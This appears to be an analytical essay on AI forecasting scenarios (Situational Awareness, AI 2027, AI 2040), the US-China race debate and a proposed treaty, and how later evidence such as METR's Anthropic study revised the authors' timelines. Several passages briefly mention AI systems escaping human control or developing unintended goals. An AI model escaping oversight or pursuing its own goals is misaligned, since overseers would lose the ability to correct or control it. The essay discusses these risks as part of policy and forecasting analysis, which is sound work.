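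The evidence about China doesn't fully support either side of the debate about a race. Transformer reports that the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Labenz spent two weeks in China and heard nobody describe AI as a race, though visitors asking about cooperation may not hear everything.

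If that picture is accurate, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team both exaggerated how hard China was trying, and about nine years of American talk about a race had not yet produced a Chinese race to AGI. The prediction of a race has been much more visibly self-fulfilling in the United States, where companies have used China as an argument for subsidies and against regulation. There are smaller signs of harm in China too. One participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the White House's 2025 AI plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for Chinese people who were arguing for safety rules. Someone at a Chinese policy institute told Labenz that he feared war, and that relaxing export controls, which predate both essays, would be the best way to begin repairing relations.

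Another critic of *Situational Awareness*, who doubts that AGI is close, thinks it reads like political propaganda. In this critic's reading, Aschenbrenner claims that only a few hundred enlightened people see what is coming, treats a government AGI project as inevitable whether or not it is good, and presents America as the only safe owner of the technology. The critic also thinks Aschenbrenner underestimates Chinese researchers by treating theft of American discoveries as the main danger, ignores Europe, and will drive people outside the United States away from AI safety. If AGI isn't imminent, the critic argues, following his advice would mean spending public money to give American companies an unfair advantage.

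A country could be behind in research and still catch up by stealing algorithms and building power plants faster, so the critic is wrong to find it contradictory that China is both too weak to build AGI and strong enough to threaten everyone. But the charge of underestimating Chinese researchers has looked stronger since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and alarmed US officials. The complaint about inevitability matters most for the objection that the prediction is self-fulfilling, because a reader who thinks the project will happen anyway has little reason to oppose it.

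Warning about a race can also help prevent one. In the example above, officials who are told that China will race think it less likely to hold back. But if they are told that an AI built in a hurry may escape everyone's control, they see less value in winning, which makes restraint more attractive. *AI 2027* makes both claims, so its effect on a reader depends on which one she believes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the danger of racing as its main argument for a treaty and includes the full text of an example agreement. The paper concedes that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, could leak sensitive information during inspections and would be expensive for industry and financial markets, but argues that racing to superintelligence is riskier. This argument can persuade only readers who already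 take the race seriously, since nobody would accept those drawbacks to prevent a race they didn't expect.

Labenz thinks belief can also help bring about a deal. In his view, people who say America will never make a deal with China are helping to make that true. He admits that American negotiators have real grievances, including their belief that China promised to stop hacking and then broke its promise. A deal between countries that don't trust each other has to let each one check what the other is doing, so optimism alone won't be enough.

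### A story about a deal

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario took most of the team's time for a year, and the team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who had a smaller part in the project, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

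Kokotajlo discussed the plan with 80,000 Hours in late July, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the plan, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. They spend a cautious decade working out how to make AI share human aims, spreading its benefits and keeping the process reversible. During that decade the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Kokotajlo wants this because superintelligence is probably only a few years away and none of the default paths to it are safe.

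The three texts use similar materials for different purposes:

| Text | What the two countries do | When superintelligence arrives | Lesson a reader might draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The US tries to stay well ahead | By 2030 | Win, and use the lead to be careful |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | They race, months apart | By the end of 2027 | Winning doesn't help if nobody controls the AI |
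| *AI 2040* | They agree to limits and verify them | 2040 | Make a deal |

A scenario writer has to explain how one event leads to the next, but can choose which event comes first. Readers of a story that begins with a Chinese theft learn to fear falling behind, while readers of one that begins with two governments wanting an agreement learn how inspections might work. A reader convinced by a story's policy lesson should look for the assumption that would reverse the lesson if it were false, such as that the winner can control its AI or that China would keep its side of a verified deal.

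Friedman objects to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation the policy needs. He notes that the plan's individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that in their own analysis the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the 3–15% covers only reaching the agreement, the countries have about a 2–8% chance of reaching it and keeping it largely intact for ten years.

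Friedman is right that the hardest part of Plan A is getting two rival governments to want it. But the best available plan can still be unlikely, and in its announcement the team calls Plan A only the "least bad plan" they know of. Some readers complained that it wasn't ambitious enough, and asked why two governments with that much political will wouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain altogether. The low odds also make it harder to accuse the team of trying to bring about a treaty by talking about it, since people who believed they could do that would probably not publicly give it at most a 15% chance.

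People can want a deal with China without expecting AGI soon. In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the subject with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects full automation around 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Yet they seem to have agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a global treaty on superintelligence. Insulting a country now makes it harder to negotiate with in the future, whether the talks happen in 2027 or 2040.

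## How have the forecasts fared, and what does that mean for readers they persuaded?

In November 2026, the *AI 2027* team forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, about when it does in their story. Ten months earlier, newspapers had reported that the team was pushing back its predicted date for the end of the world. A reader who took "AGI in 2027" from the story and never thought about it again would now be close to the team's view, but only because she missed two large revisions that roughly cancelled out, the first towards later dates and the second towards earlier ones.

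### Aschenbrenner's trends and his conclusions

For his March 2026 review of *Situational Awareness*, Jamie Harris used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and then had Google's Gemini criticise the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts but left the judgments to the models, which makes the review a quick survey rather than an expert assessment. Readers soon found things to correct.

Harris first called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two isn't bad, especially with three months to go. A few months later, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still reported revenue well behind the prediction.

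That scorecard's main table has so far marked only one forecast "wrong", the one about open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies kept their algorithms secret. Instead, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max are three to six months behind the best private ones, at a fraction of the price. Chinese developers may have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they depend on it, Aschenbrenner was right that the important discoveries would stay in a few American companies, but this did not protect those companies' lead as he expected.

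The graders disagree most about his claims on China. One saw no sign of the arms race he described or of state-sponsored theft of AI models. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which partly supports him, but pointed out that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. A government racing to AGI would be unlikely to do that. The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence against him, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

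A live scorecard inspired by Harris's review lists three of Aschenbrenner's themes as on track: how fast models improve, how fast computing power grows and how much companies spend on it. He had good data for most of this. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project remain open. His critics mostly doubted that more computation would lead to an AI that can do a researcher's job, and accurate predictions about computation don't test that.

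### Grading *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compare the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. If a number doubles in six months in the story and takes a year in reality, its pace is 50%. They put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%. These are some of the individual results:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
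|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the overestimate. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited problems its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

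The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason for choosing the lowest figure is sensible, but the difference between 65% and 75% doesn't mean much.

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace looked more like 75%. By August, the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was 70–90%. Some of this increase may come from a change in what they counted, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had fared badly. The largest new miss they recorded was how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey they had chosen. They also saw no sign of the Chinese government merging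 the country's AI projects, as it does in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up".

Steve Newman argued on his blog, Second Thoughts, that the most important measure, "uplift" (how much AI speeds up AI research), was also the worst, and reported it as only 17% of the prediction. Kokotajlo replied that the number was so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. They now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed, but that its help has since grown at about the expected rate. Newman corrected his post. (Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, but this is probably a slip, since 83% of the predicted pace would have been one of the team's better results and wouldn't have needed an explanation.)

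Suppose the scenario had AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 40% a year later, but the actual speedup went from 3% to 12%. Both speedups doubled twice. A grader who keeps the original starting point of 10% would see growth only from 10% to 12%, which is about an eighth of the predicted growth, measured in doublings. Kokotajlo is right that this exaggerates the problem. But a speedup that started at 3% is still 1.7 doublings behind schedule. If each doubling takes five months, that is a delay of almost nine months, even though the growth rate was correct.

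Predictions for 2025 also don't test the story's boldest part. One of Newman's readers called *AI 2027* two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a massive leap, and said getting the first right doesn't imply the second. Newman thinks people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress will predict much the same things until AGI arrives. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but worries that it may not be obvious enough to change many people's minds. The authors have since changed their own forecasts a great deal in response to such evidence.

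### Later, then earlier

To follow these changes, a reader has to keep three milestones apart. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is what the team calls AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, Lifland lists both men's medians for AGI:

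| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After publication, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. Lifland's reasons included the corrections to the coding model and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Lifland also says he can't fully remember why he had moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

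In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and began forecasting what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. It had not made clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing development, so part of any change from those forecasts may come from the new condition.

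In his simplest calculation in August, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. The evidence for the first guess was poor. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them four times as fast, while METR's trial measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

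METR published better evidence on November 5, from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by that estimate, using AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

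Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, whereas Lifland's previous median had been around 2030. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, though in January Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2030.

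That is a very large change to base mostly on one report about one company. METR's full range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24. Outsiders can't check the 80% either. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

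Other readers of the METR report drew different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that simply extrapolating the acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already reporting rapid acceleration. This is a little harsh, because companies that sell AI benefit from such claims, and METR gave outsiders their first independent check on them.

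Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they leave out the complications of real work. It draws on data about how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would imply. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so they could both be right. AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic while the length of tasks it can finish alone grows slowly at OpenAI.

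### A postponed doomsday

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as vindication and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus added that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. Kokotajlo hadn't said that, and a median of 2030 still allows a substantial chance of AGI before the term ends in January 2029.

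On November 22, *AI 2027* added a note to its website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the authors' mode, not their median. The note is clear, but it came more than seven months after publication.

It also didn't prevent the headlines of January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) translates as "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which begins "The end comes later", relayed a story from The Guardian. Antena 3 did mention that 2027 had been only the most likely date and that other team members expected later ones.

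The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median. If a forecaster whose mode was 2027 moved her median from 2029 to 2030, a newspaper that made this comparison would report a three-year delay instead of a one-year delay.

Some newspapers also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, because the new model's website used Lifland's settings by default. They reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, but his own median was late 2029. The project admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. Journalists made the mistakes, but the year in AI 2027's title and the website's default settings made them easy to make.

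The stories correctly reported that the authors had moved their dates later. But readers of those stories would have been wrong to conclude that the danger was over, or that the authors had ever been sure about 2027.

### Right for bad reasons

Titotal was right about the bug in the *AI 2027* model, and will still have been right if AI surpasses human researchers in 2027, even though many people will then say that *AI 2027* was right and its critics were wrong. A forecaster can pick the correct year with a broken method, and one who reasons well can still miss, because events given a 30% chance should happen only three times in ten.

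Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder shows why it is risky to judge reasoning by the latest result. In April 2025, the team's model gave December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he suspected the model had problems he didn't know about. It did, and in August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than a coder, in 2027. That made the flawed model's date look closer than his own, but his decision in April 2025 to distrust an untested model was still sensible.

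A single outcome is also weaker evidence about a forecaster than people tend to think. The original model gave a superhuman coder about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the corrected one gave 30%. A reader who trusts the two equally beforehand should put 65% of her trust in the original if the coder arrives by then (55 divided by 55 plus 30), and 61% in the corrected one if it doesn't (70 divided by 70 plus 45). Neither result would come close to settling which model was better, and her knowledge of the bug should count for much more.

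She should also be careful about which parts of the story she grades. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wrote what they thought most likely about broad matters such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. He recalls giving about a 10–20% chance to the particular goals the story's AI develops. If real AI systems develop different goals, that is what the authors expected, and it isn't evidence about the date either way.

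### When to have changed one's mind

Someone who finished *AI 2027* believing that AGI would arrive in 2027 should have revised that belief the same day, because Scott Alexander's launch post gave later medians. After that, the right changes depended on why she believed the date. If she trusted the authors' judgment, she should roughly have followed their medians:

| When | What she could have learned | A reasonable change |
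|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 | Treat 2027 as the most likely year, but less likely than not |
| Summer 2025 | The coding model had errors, and both authors moved later | Lower the chance of 2027 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Progress was at about 65% of the story's pace | Centre the forecast on 2030 or later, and keep some chance of 2027 |
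| April to August 2026 | The pace was closer to 75%, and the authors moved earlier | Move part of the way back |
| November 2026 | METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic | Raise the chance of 2027 considerably |

Readers who had relied on the website's graph or the coding model had more to revise in the summer of 2025, because the errors directly affected their evidence. Readers convinced by the story that AI could speed up its own development had less to revise, because a slow 2025 was a reason to push the date back but only a weak reason to doubt the mechanism. The METR report is better evidence for that mechanism than anything in the story.

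The February grading also lets readers convert the pace of progress into dates. In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. A reader who dropped the subject after the January headlines would have been wrong to do so, even by the authors' most pessimistic estimate of their own accuracy.

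A reader's new forecast should include the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and several rival companies have supported him. If they do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors can fairly say that their forecast didn't cover that case, though critics can fairly object that this makes it very hard to prove wrong. The reader could avoid this dispute by writing down now what she would count as a slowdown and her probabilities for 2027 with and without one.
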